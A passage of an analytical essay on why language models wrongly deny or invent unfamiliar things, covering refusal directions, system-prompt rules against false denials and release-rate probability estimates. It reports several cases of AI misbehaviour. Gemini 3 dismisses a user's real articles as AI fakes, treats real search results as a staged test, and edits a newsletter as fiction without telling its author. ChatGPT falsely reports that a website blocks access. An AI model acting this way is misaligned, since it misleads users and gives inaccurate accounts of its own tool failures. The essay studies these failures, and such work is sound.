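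Even this small overlap affected the answers. When asked about an invented film character, the model first said it could not recall the character. Subtracting the safety direction made it name an invented actress in the role. Steering along the knowledge or safety direction changed abstention for all three reasons, while steering along the ambiguity direction affected knowledge questions but not safety ones. A developer who tries to reduce needless safety refusals could therefore make a model more likely to invent facts.

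Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much closer agreement between knowledge and safety refusals than Itai and colleagues did, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. By the same calculation, the two directions have about half to nearly two thirds in common. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Son and colleagues used 213 sets of questions matched for topic as well as wording, kept only those on which all six models declined and answered as intended, and reported the layer where the directions agreed most. Itai and colleagues did not match topics across the three reasons, and compared directions from the layers where steering worked best.

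A simple classifier that Son and colleagues trained to detect safety refusals from activations also classified 80–86% of the knowledge questions correctly. One trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. They conclude that a model's earlier layers determine whether it refuses and its later layers determine the reason. If the same order holds within knowledge refusals, whether the model declines may be determined before it distinguishes something that does not exist from something that may be too new for it to know. They did not test that distinction.

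When Itai and colleagues asked the unaltered model who edits the *Canberra Times*, it responded that it could not confirm the current editor without real-time data. After they subtracted the knowledge direction, which they had computed from real and invented names, the model made up an editor. The same mechanism may therefore produce caution about both outdated knowledge and invented things, though this is a single answer from a small model.

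### Familiarity and existence

A thing can be familiar without existing, and can exist without being familiar.

| | Exists | Does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model | Michael Jordan | Quahog, Rhode Island |
| Unfamiliar to the model | iPhone Duo | Octave of Florian |

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates fictional things that models have probably read about from newly made-up claims that no model has seen. The first group includes Quahog (the setting of an American cartoon), fictional medicines, and words from invented languages.

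The familiarity signal also depends on what each model has read. In his second study, Brzezinka scored 1,200 real Polish people and places and compared the scores with how often people read their Wikipedia pages. The correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in models trained heavily on Polish text, and at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. In one case, further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28. Training can therefore change how familiar a real name is to a model.

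No published experiment seems to show a model distinguishing new things from invented ones. Ferrando and colleagues came closest, using 283 songs released after their models' training data ended.

| Model | Songs that activated the unknown-name feature | Songs that activated the known-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

New songs mostly registered as unknown. Some titles may have overlapped with the training data, which could explain part of the known-name activity. The test included no invented songs, so it doesn't show whether the features respond differently to them. The knowledge pairs of Itai and colleagues include real and invented names, but none that were new.

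A trained model's activations probably differ little between unfamiliar names of real things and names of things that don't exist. The same prompt always produces the same activations, so "iPhone Duo" would look equally unfamiliar before and after Apple announced the phone. Any information about whether a new thing exists has to come from the form of its name or the rest of the prompt.

Rare things are different, because the training data may mention them a few times and leave a faint trace. In the first study, Brzezinka found that obscure real names separated from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.82, while famous names separated from obscure ones at 0.96 or better. Suppose the separation is 0.76 and the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The best dividing line would then put 69% of each group on the correct side. Falling on the "invented" side would multiply a name's odds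 of being real by 31/69, or 0.45. That lowers a probability of 50% to 31%, but a probability of 90% only to 80%. The signal is useful, but it cannot justify firmly denying the existence of something a user has probably seen.

Testing whether a model recalls facts about a name, rather than whether the name is familiar, has the same problem. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) examined the strongest candidate words inside Phi-2, a small model, as it completed sentences about the heights of mountains. Phi-2 gave Mount Cook its real height of 3,724 metres and the invented Mount Silverhorn a height of about 2,800 metres, with nearly equal confidence. Mount Cook brought up candidates such as "climbers", while Mount Silverhorn brought up only round numbers. A real mountain that nobody had written about would presumably also bring up only round numbers. *Contrastive Projection* also warns that a word's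 absence from the list of strongest candidates limits how strong its signal could be but does not prove that it has none.

### What a name's form can add

The familiarity features respond to more than odd wording. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity with how easily the model could predict each token, and the correlation never exceeded 0.07. A name's form may still carry some information. Because obscure and invented names are both largely unfamiliar, Brzezinka treats the separation of 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on what form contributes.

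Part of any such difference can come from the way researchers invent names. Among the Polish athletes, the number of tokens in a name alone separated famous from invented names at 0.61 to 0.68. A model tuned on those names might learn to distrust long names, so it would miss short invented ones and wrongly doubt real athletes whose names are long.

A version number is more promising evidence. If a company released versions 5, 6 and 7 of a program at yearly intervals before the cutoff, version 8 is likely to follow. But people who make up a name, or repeat a rumour, also tend to choose the next number. The form of a name is evidence of existence only to the extent that it is more common among real new names than among invented ones. If 60% of real new names and 50% of invented ones continue a series, the form multiplies the odds of existence by only 1.2, which raises a probability of 50% to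 55%. An unexpected form is also weak evidence against existence, since companies change their naming habits. If a model had predicted that the next iPhone's name would include a number, the Duo's name would have lowered its estimate of the probability that the phone existed.

A date in the question is much more useful than an unfamiliar name. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, created training examples in which the answer for an invented event dated before the model's cutoff is that the model has no record of it, and the answer for a later event is that it falls after the cutoff. The model can learn this distinction from the date in the question, but the name alone would not be enough. Learning to abstain is not sufficient either. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B relevant facts about simulated future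 events, it still abstained on 73% of the questions.

A plausible author is riskier evidence that something exists than a version number. If a user attributes an unfamiliar paper to a researcher who works on that subject, the paper is somewhat more likely to be real, but people who fabricate references also choose plausible authors. The author's name can also activate the features that suppress a refusal, as Karpathy's did, and lead the model to describe a paper that was not in its training data.

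## False denials in deployed systems and the instructions developers write against them

A model probably represents a new thing and an invented one in much the same way, so its reply to an unfamiliar name depends a good deal on what it assumes today's date is and on its developer's instructions. Users have reported models both denying that real new things exist and accepting invented ones as real.

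### Gemini 3 and the year

Andrej Karpathy, the researcher whose name misled Claude 3.5 Haiku, tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release in November 2025. The model denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy gave it articles and images, it replied that he had produced them with AI. It called genuine Wikipedia entries fakes and cited small details in image search results as proof. He then noticed he had not turned on its search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and agreed that he was right. Karpathy thinks he may have had an early version with an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation.

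The articles had no effect because the model's explanation, that the user was playing a trick, accounted for them as well as the truth did. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance that the year is 2025 and a 95% chance that the user is faking it. An honest user and a skilled trickster would both supply convincing articles, so ten articles leave the 5% unchanged. Karpathy did not control the search results, so they were better evidence. If such results were certain to appear in 2025 and had a one in a thousand chance of appearing otherwise, they would raise the probability that the year is 2025 from 5% to 98%.

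The 5% is also a bad starting point. If a developer releases a model eight months after its training data ends and people use it evenly over the next year, every conversation takes place at least eight months after the data ends, and the average one takes place 14 months after. A model that assumes no time has passed has no reason to set d to 0 for anything, so it treats every new phone as one its training data should have mentioned.

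Turning on search does not always solve the problem. In February 2026, another user asked Gemini 3 Pro ordinary questions with search available and read the reasoning that Google displays beside the answer.

| Question | How the reasoning treated the search results |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | As satire or an alternate history, because they carried dates in 2026 and named JD Vance as vice president |
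| Which language models are at the frontier? | As speculation about future models, such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 |
| Did the vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*? | As simulated results in a test of the model |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | As material for a forecast that the user wanted written as news |

The model had the correct date, 12 February 2026, but took it as another sign of a test. It also treated the search tool as part of the trick, so more search results could not change its conclusion. The user still found the answers nearly always reasonable, because the model answered from the results as if they were the rules of a hypothetical scenario. The fourth case is the most worrying, because falsely denying the date can lead a model to invent events by writing a forecast as news.

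In November 2025, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue. In its reasoning, the model described the newsletter as fiction set in the future and GPT-5 as not a real model, but it returned its edits without mentioning this. Editing the newsletter as fiction would mean checking it for consistency but not for accuracy, so the model could easily have missed a factual error.

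Blair suspects that Google trained the model too heavily on evaluations, which would have taught it to expect tests everywhere. If half of the prompts describing a strange future were staged in training but only one in a thousand were staged in public use, a suspicion that was sensible in training would nearly always be wrong after release. Training a model to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages could have a similar effect, since it rewards distrust of odd text. Nobody outside Google has tested either explanation.

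The suspicion did not make Gemini 3 Pro cautious in general. On a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, it answered 53% of questions correctly, the highest share at the time. It gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the remaining questions, or about 41% of all questions. The model could thus both reject real events and invent facts, so reducing one error would not necessarily have increased the other.

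### New version names in coding tools

Software versions and model names change often, and coding assistants have to write them exactly. A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, wrote in November 2025 that Gemini's output expressed doubt about the date in a substantial fraction of their sessions, and sometimes about web search results too.

A false denial can do more damage in code than in conversation. Suppose a programmer's code requests the model "claude-opus-5-5", which was released after the assistant's training data ends. The assistant may take the name for a typo and change it to "claude-opus-5". Both names are valid, so the program runs without an error but uses an older model. In a conversation, the programmer would have read the denial and could have objected.

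Anthropic guards against false denials in its own chat products by listing its current models in the system prompt. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026), an Indonesian page that reproduces the English instructions, includes a prompt dated 9 November 2026 that lists Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as available. Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, so it could not have learned these names in training. The version from ten days earlier lists Fable 5.1 instead of 5.2, which shows that such a list can go out of date within days.

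The list also comes with a warning that Claude's product knowledge ends there and that details may have changed. If a user asks about anything else, Claude should send them to Anthropic's website. So Anthropic wants Claude to read the list under the open-world assumption.

These protections do not reach most coding tools. Anthropic's prompt updates do not apply to its API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026). Those companies have to supply the date and new model names themselves. Willison points out that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code, its own coding tool. A programmer can still check a model name without relying on the assistant, because the provider's list of current models is a closed world for such names.

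### Failed page fetches

A model can also mistake a fault in its tools for a fact about the world. *An Epistemic Failure* (Tow, 2026) describes a case from October 2026, when Tow asked ChatGPT to read 187 documents on his website, which has an archive of his essays and inventions, and suggest questions for visitors. ChatGPT read some but repeatedly told him that others were inaccessible. It suggested that the site was blocking crawlers or restricting access, then gave editorial advice that accounted for the supposed restrictions.

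Tow controls the server, so he could check. He had Claude request all 187 pages without logging in, and every one loaded with the correct text. The site blocks some crawlers from every page but lets OpenAI's through, so the block could not explain why two disputed documents failed to load when others did. After Tow objected several times, ChatGPT found one of the missing documents by another route through its own search system. He could not identify the fault inside that system.

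Suppose that 1% of the pages a user asks about are unreachable, and that the tool fails on 2% of the rest. After a failed fetch, the chance that the page is unreachable is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 34%. A model that responded to every failed fetch with "this page is inaccessible" would therefore be wrong about two times in three, whereas "I could not open this page" would always be true. In Tow's case, ChatGPT had already read other pages on the site, which was further evidence against a site-wide block but did not rule out a fault affecting particular addresses.

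Faults of that kind seem to occur. Tow cites a report that a website operator filed with OpenAI on 14 October 2026. One of the operator's pages loaded through OpenAI's tool but failed when its address had a tracking code on the end, although an ordinary program got identical text from both addresses. For some of the failures, the server logs contained no matching request. The operator did not claim to know why, and asked OpenAI for a record that would distinguish a failed visit from a decision made inside its cache, which holds saved copies of pages. Tow also found a May 2025 complaint about public pages that ChatGPT could not open, including an article that loaded once and failed twenty minutes later.

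Even when a search succeeds, the model may read few of the pages it finds. Tow summarises an August 2026 investigation by RESONEO, which found that ChatGPT had opened 759 of the 61,332 pages its searches turned up, or about 1.2%. For the rest, it relied on short extracts or nothing at all. Some of the pages were saved copies more than ninety days old. A phone launched last month would be missing from a three-month-old copy of its manufacturer's catalogue. A web search can therefore have its own cutoff date, which the user cannot easily see.

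### What individual reports can establish

Each of these reports shows that an error can occur. The Gemini reports also give indirect evidence of how it occurs, because Google shows users a summary of the model's reasoning. Even the full written reasoning may not include everything that affects the model's answer.

The reports cannot show how often the errors occur. Suppose people ask a model about unfamiliar things a hundred million times a day. If it falsely denied one in a million of them, it would make 100 false denials a day, enough for a steady stream of complaints online. If it falsely denied one in a thousand, it would make 100,000, but the complaints that reach a wide audience might look much the same. People also choose which conversations to post, and they probably post arguments about what year it is more often than correct answers about a phone.

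Some false denials are also very unlikely to be reported. Karpathy and Tow could tell that the model was wrong because Karpathy knew the year and Tow owned the server. A student who believes a model's claim that a paper does not exist has no reason to complain. Posted cases will therefore mostly involve famous things that the user can easily verify, and denials of obscure papers or local festivals will be underreported. To measure the rate of false denials, a researcher would need a random sample of conversations or a controlled test with newly released things.

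Newer models may also behave differently, because Gemini 3 is a year old and its developer has had time to correct a failure that users noticed on the first day.

### Anthropic's instructions since 2024

Developers' instructions are evidence of the behaviour they want, and often of a mistake they have seen. Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). The prompts' rules about events after the training cutoff have changed several times since then.

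| Date | Model | End of knowledge given in the prompt | Rule for claims about later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | Answer as a highly informed person from April 2024 would |
| 9 September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | Never call them unverified or rumours, and mention the cutoff |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | April 2024 | Never suggest that they are inaccurate or only alleged, because Claude "can't know either way" |
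| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | Avoid agreeing or denying, explain that Claude often can't know, and suggest web search |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny what Claude cannot verify without search |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | The same, and admit when it cannot verify a name or fact |

From the start, Anthropic's instructions included a comparison between the model and an informed person. The comparison is a good one, because someone who knew the news up to April 2024 and was talking to a person from the following October would expect to have missed a great deal and would not accuse the other person of making up the news. Yet within two months, Anthropic added an explicit rule against calling later events rumours, which suggests that the comparison alone had not been enough.

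Under the September rule, a model could still avoid the word "rumour" but say that something had "allegedly" happened, which would cast nearly as much doubt on it. The October version ruled out this softer denial and gave a reason for the rule. It also allowed Claude to discuss such an event and its implications without confirming or denying it, which is more useful than only stating the cutoff. For example, Claude can help someone who has just bought a new phone choose a case, even if the phone does not appear in its training data.

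Older models do not always get the newer rules. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2026), a Chinese page with the English prompt, contains a version dated 29 May 2026. Opus 3's knowledge ends in August 2023, 33 months earlier, but its prompt still has the comparison with an informed person and none of the newer rules. Under its rule for obscure subjects, Opus 3 must add a reminder that it may hallucinate if an answer contains precise information that probably appears only once or twice on the internet. This rule covers only false affirmations, because a model that denies that a village festival exists gives no precise information to warn about.

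The newest wording comes closer to covering such denials. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page, instructs Claude to admit when it cannot verify a name, figure or fact, and to say it doesn't know "rather than guessing" when it has no real basis for an answer. A denial based only on unfamiliarity is also a guess, although Anthropic does not say so explicitly.

None of this shows how well the models follow the rules. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* still warns that Claude "may get confused when prompted about current events".

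### Events supplied in the prompt

For one event, Anthropic went further and told the model what had happened. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Anthropic suspended access to both because of export controls imposed by the US Department of Commerce. It restored access on 1 July. The prompt for Opus 5, in Anthropic's French page *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives these dates and says that Claude knows about the events only from the notice it contains. The prompt tells Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and to look for newer information if it can search.

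Willison (2026) describes the notice as a way to stop Claude from giving incorrect answers about the episode. A model that judged the story by plausibility alone would be especially likely to deny it, because no government had made Anthropic withdraw a newly released model before and the story sounds invented. The general rule would have prevented the denial, but Anthropic's own product would then, oddly, have neither confirmed nor denied what had happened to the company's other products. With the notice, the model has a reliable source for the event, so the event's absence from its training data no longer matters. Anthropic was still using the notice on 9 November.

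A prompt can also supply an event from before the cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6 has reliable knowledge up to the end of May 2025, but Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) includes a version from November 2026 that names the winner of the November 2024 US presidential election and gives the inauguration date. Anthropic does not explain why, and the lines may be left over from an older prompt. But old text can outweigh new text in training data, as the Wikipedia experiments showed, and people wrote a great deal about the election before the result was known. A model could have learned the result and still treat it as unknown.

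Notices like these work well for a few events that many users will ask about. They cannot cover every new paper and product, because a developer would have to predict the questions and pay to process the extra text in every conversation.

### Instructions that remain unpublished

The published rules apply to only some conversations. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use other, unpublished versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt, the model replied that more instructions follow the core prompt, including some on web search and citations. This is the model's own account, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

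This leaves out the instructions that would be most useful to compare with the Gemini cases. By February 2026, Gemini's problem was that it rejected correct results it had found. A rule about claims that a model cannot verify without search does not address this. The model needs instructions saying that recent search results will often differ from what it would predict, that a page dated after its cutoff is not suspicious for that reason, and that it should report a failed fetch as its own failure. Anthropic may well give Claude such instructions, but outsiders cannot check.

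### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI sets out its intended model behaviour in a longer document, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version covers all the models behind OpenAI's products, including those that other companies reach through its API, so its scope is broader than that of Anthropic's chat prompts (OpenAI, 2025). The Spec includes default behaviours for honesty and factuality (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, and describes the work of bringing the models into line with it as ongoing (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

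The headings of an earlier version, which *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists, include "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty". The second is a guideline, the kind of rule that a developer or user can override most easily. Both headings are relevant to false denials, but a rule in such general terms can only help a model that recognises its own uncertainty. Gemini 3 was not lying when it told Karpathy that his articles were fakes, and it showed little doubt. A more specific instruction, such as Anthropic's ban on calling later events rumours, applies even when the model feels no need for caution. (A specific rule has the opposite weakness, since it covers only the cases that its writers thought of.)

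In Blair's session, Google's system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but Gemini 3 treated this as part of the fiction. Supplying a date is therefore not enough if the model does not connect it with the end of its own training. A commenter on the February report suggested telling the model that its knowledge would one day be months old, and that the news would then surprise it as much as someone who had spent those months in a cave. This is similar to Anthropic's comparison to an informed person from the past. No published comparison shows whether such a sentence would have prevented the failure.

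### Whether "can't know either way" fits every claim

Absence from a model's training data is no evidence about things from after the cutoff, but the model can often judge claims about them from other evidence, and should do so rather than refuse to take a position. If a user claims that Steve Jobs presented the iPhone Duo in September 2026, the model can deny that he did, because Jobs died in 2011. If a user claims that Apple introduced a new iPhone that month, the model can reply that this is very likely, because Apple did so every September from 2012 to 2025 except in 2020.

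Anthropic has moved its wording in this direction. In October 2024 it wrote that Claude could not know either way, but in the 2026 versions it wrote that Claude "often" cannot. The rule against confirming or denying claims now covers only those that Claude cannot verify without search. Its effect still depends on what the model treats as verification. Jobs's death settles the first claim, but thirteen September launches only make the second probable, and a cautious model might treat both claims as unverifiable.

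The rule can also make a model too cautious about things that change slowly. One user asked Claude Sonnet 4 about the social status of Black people in Alabama "in June" and told it not to search the web. It replied that it had no specific information about changes in June 2025 because its knowledge ended that January, though the user had not asked about changes. Social conditions rarely shift much in five months, so the model could have described them as of January and added that they were probably similar in June.

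A related problem affects the last months of training data. Sonnet 4.6 has some data up to January 2026, but its prompt instructs it to avoid agreeing with claims about anything after August 2025. A clear memory of an event from October 2025 is still good evidence that the event happened, even though coverage of those months is too thin for the absence of a memory to be informative.

Staying neutral about a claim can do harm when it is suspicious for reasons other than its absence from the training data. Suppose a user receives a text message that asks for bank details and says a government refund scheme began last month. The model cannot determine whether the scheme exists, but it can recognize the kind of message fraudsters often send. It should point this out and suggest checking the government's website, instead of only mentioning its training cutoff.

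"I can't know" is the wrong answer to questions about well-covered subjects from long before the cutoff. If a user claims that a Soviet cosmonaut walked on the Moon in 1971, the model should deny it firmly. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, all of them American, and a thirteenth would appear in an enormous number of documents. Anthropic's rules do not prevent such a denial, because they cover only events that may have happened after the cutoff. However, training a model to express uncertainty about recent events risks making it express uncertainty about every subject.

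The relevant date is when people could first have written about the thing. Sophocles died in 406 BC, but scholars could have found one of his lost plays last week. A model told of such a find can truthfully reply that none was known at its cutoff, but it should leave open whether there has been one since.

The largest gap in the published rules concerns things that are old but obscure. An unfamiliar festival from 1987 predates the training cutoff, so the rules about later events do not stop a model from denying that it existed. The instruction not to guess helps only if the model treats its denial as a guess.

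Anthropic has written a stricter rule for one kind of non-existence claim. In the prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, it instructs Claude not to claim that it lacks access to something, such as a user's calendar, until it has searched for a suitable tool and found none. A denial after that search is well founded because Claude has looked where the tool would be. For the festival, the equivalent would be checking a complete list of the village's events for 1987, and a model without that list can only reply that it has no record of the festival.

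## Release rates and the calculation of a calibrated answer

Most things people ask about could be newer than a model's training data, so the right answer depends partly on how many things of that kind have appeared since the data ended. This does not apply to things known to predate the end of the data, such as a festival held in 1987.

### How fast new things appear

arXiv is the world's largest server for preprints, research papers that authors post without waiting for a journal. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. On 1 October it began limiting all authors more strictly, because AI tools had made it possible to write papers much faster. October still set a record of 42,152, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising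 despite author cap* (2026) reports.

The Python Package Index, where programmers publish Python code, gained more than 130,000 projects in 2025 (PyPI, 2025). In March 2026, *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026) argued that AI had not visibly increased the number of new packages. Gallagher and Dimmendaal soon had to add an update, because more than 25,000 new packages appeared that month, nearly double the number in March 2025.

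Medicines appear far more slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* lists 46 drugs new to the American market, the latest from 9 October. Its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025* also lists 46, for the whole year, and an FDA report on 2025 gives an average of 38 a year since 2007.

AI models are a small class, but people often ask about them. Anthropic's *Release notes* and *Claude Platform release notes* together list twelve Claude launches between 5 February and 9 November 2026, counting each Fable model and its restricted counterpart, Mythos, as one launch.

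| Class | Latest count | Average pace | Earlier count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints submitted to arXiv | 42,152 in October 2026 | 1,360 a day | 20,569 in September 2024 |
| New Python packages | Over 25,000 in March 2026 | 800 a day | About half as many in March 2025 |
| Novel drugs in the United States | 46 from January to 9 October 2026 | One every 6 days | 46 in all of 2025 |
| Claude models | 12 from 5 February to 9 November 2026 | One every 25 days | 3 from September to December 2025 |

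The rate also depends on what counts as one new thing. Programmers uploaded more than 3.9 million files to the Python index in 2025, about thirty for each new project, because a project has many versions and a version can have several files. The FDA approved 123 drug products that year, counting new forms of older drugs. A model may therefore give accurate information about a drug but wrongly state that it doesn't come as a tablet.

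### The chance of a release since the cutoff

Suppose that releases occur independently at a constant average rate λ, and that a gap g separates the end of a model's reliable knowledge from today. The expected number of releases in the gap is λg, and

P(at least one release) = 1 − e^(−λg)

This is the search formula again, with waiting time in place of effort.

In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 4.7 on 16 April and 4.8 on 28 May. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 5.1 on 1 September and 5.2 on 9 November. The intervals between releases were 70 and 42 days for Opus and 84 and 69 days for Fable, an average of 66 days. On 6 December, someone might mention a new version from one of these series to a model whose knowledge ended on 30 June, 159 days earlier. The chance that the series has had at least one release since 30 June is 1 − e^(−159/66), or about 91%.

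That example leaves out Opus 5 (24 July) and Opus 5.5 (22 September). Including them adds intervals of 57 and 60 days, which lowers the average to 64 days and raises the chance to 92%.

Half of these eight releases came after June, so the model could not have used them to estimate the rate. But its training data could have covered Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, and the next three Opus versions. The intervals between these four releases average 62 days, which also gives 92%. Without Opus 4.8, which came out only a month before the data ended, the estimate would still be 89%.

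A handful of intervals does not pin down the rate very precisely. If n intervals add up to S days, then averaging over the rates that could have produced them, with a standard vague prior, gives the chance of no release in the next g days as

(S / (S + g))ⁿ

which has the same form as Solow's p-value. The four intervals in the original example add up to 265 days, so the chance of no release is (265/424)⁴, or 15%, and the chance of at least one falls from 91% to 85%.

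But the releases are more regular than the formula assumes. If they were independent, many intervals would be very short and a few very long, with a standard deviation about equal to the average. The six intervals actually range from 42 to 84 days, with a standard deviation of 14. (The longest includes 19 days during which Anthropic had suspended Fable 5.) A gap of 159 days without a release would be nearly twice the longest of these intervals, so the real chance of a release by then is probably higher than the formula gives. Right after a launch, the formula gives too high a chance. It gives a 28% chance of a successor within three weeks, although none of the six came in less than six weeks.

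If releases come exactly every T days, the chance of a release during a gap of g days is g/T for someone who doesn't know where in the cycle the gap began, and it reaches 1 when g equals T. For someone who knows the dates, the chance is 0 until the next release is due and 1 afterwards. Apple's autumn iPhone launch comes close to this schedule. At one launch a year, the formula for independent releases gives a 28% chance of a launch between the end of June and the end of October, and a 57% chance between the end of October and the end of the following August. But an autumn launch is almost certain in the first period and almost impossible in the second, because only the first includes September.

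For papers, packages and drugs, the formula quickly gives a chance too close to 1 to be useful. At one new drug every six days, the chance of at least one in a month is over 99%, but that doesn't show that the drug a user has named is real. The model needs an estimate of how many of the real things people ask about are newer than its training data, as a share of the total. On the FDA list, 23 of the 46 drugs were approved after the end of June. If patients in mid-October asked equally often about each drug approved so far that year, half of their questions would be about drugs too new for a model whose training data ends in June. The 2025 rate would have predicted only about 13 approvals between the end of June and mid-October.

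### When the rate itself changes

If the rate is growing steadily, the expected number of releases is λ₀(e^(kg) − 1)/k instead of λg, where λ₀ is the rate at the start of the gap and k is the growth rate. A model with knowledge up to September 2024 that assumed a constant 20,569 preprints a month would expect about 494,000 in the next two years. Steady growth to the actual figure for September 2026 gives a total of about 705,000. This difference, though large, would rarely change how the model should answer.

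Unsolved problems in mathematics changed much more abruptly. "Nobody has proved it" used to be one of the safest negative statements a model could make, because a problem open for decades would very probably still be open a year later.

The conjecture VP ≠ VNP is a good example. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers. To calculate the determinant, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and each column, multiplies the chosen entries together, and adds up the products, giving half of them a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of n. The conjecture is that this is impossible for the permanent.

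The question of whether VP equals VNP had been open since the late 1970s. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that they differ, and OpenAI released another later the same day (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in the Computational Complexity post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the number of operations Anthropic proved necessary grows roughly like 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

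For a model whose knowledge ends in June 2026, the conjecture had been open for about 47 years. If those years are treated as a single interval, the formula above gives a chance of 0.4 / 47.4, or less than 1%, that a proof appears in the next 146 days. A model that reasoned this way the day after the proofs came out would have confidently concluded that there were none.

By then the old rate no longer applied, because on 6 October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that this was more progress in theoretical computer science in a day than in the previous three decades, and that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Even a 5% chance of a proof in one such release is about six times the chance estimated for the whole gap from 47 years without a proof.

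Decades of failed attempts are a kind of search effort, but only for the methods that people thought of. Bill Gasarch co-wrote a new textbook with chapters on three conjectures, each stating that no algorithm for a certain problem could beat a certain speed. The problems are finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, finding the shortest routes between all points in a network, and deciding whether a logical formula can be true. In October, AI systems found faster algorithms for all three, which made those chapters obsolete, according to *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog Gasarch writes with Fortnow. In a note he had drafted two years earlier, Gasarch's first reason for believing each conjecture was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. He added that this was worth noting but was not mathematical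 evidence.

Gasarch tried to adjust to the new pace by shortening how long he would wait for a better result. In October, OpenAI had found a way to multiply large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from n^2.371. He decided that if nobody improved on 2.25 within 23 days, or perhaps 35, he would suspect that it was optimal. (He took the numbers from two long-jump records that lasted 23 and 35 years.) According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), it never occurred to him that someone might prove 2.25 optimal, which OpenAI did in November.

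The faster rate doesn't carry over to every open problem. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, is still open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The new proof that VP ≠ VNP concerns calculations built only from addition and multiplication, which may be much weaker than ordinary computation. Aaronson is less sure, and thinks a proof could come the next day or in a year. He had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when one of the three conjectures fell, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. That increase multiplies the odds by only about 1.26, and it concerns whether P ≠ NP is true, not whether anyone has proved it.

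A model is unlikely to predict such a sudden change in the rate, but it can date its statement so that a later result doesn't make it false. "Nobody had proved VP ≠ VNP by June 2026" is still true, even though the undated version, "nobody has proved VP ≠ VNP", became false on 23 November.

### Three explanations for silence

The basic rule considered only whether a thing is real. Once things can be newer than the model's knowledge, there are three possibilities, whose prior weights add up to 1:

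- N: the thing is not real.
- O: the thing is real and older than the cutoff.
- R: the thing is real and appeared after the cutoff.

If the thing is not real or appeared after the cutoff, the model is certain to be silent. If it is older, the model is silent with probability 1 − d. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(exists | silence) = [O(1 − d) + R] / [N + O(1 − d) + R]

Take N = 0.1, O = 0.6, R = 0.3 and d = 0.95.

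| Explanation | Prior weight | Weight × chance of silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not real | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 23% |
| Real and older | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 7% |
| Real and newer | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 70% |

The thing has a 77% chance of existing, even though the model would recognize 95% of the older things. If the model treated every real thing as older, it would get 0.045 / 0.145, or 31%.

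Better training data would hardly change the answer. As d approaches 1, O(1 − d) approaches 0 and the probability falls toward R/(N + R), which is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Absence from the training data cannot lower it further, because R represents things that no model with this cutoff could know about.

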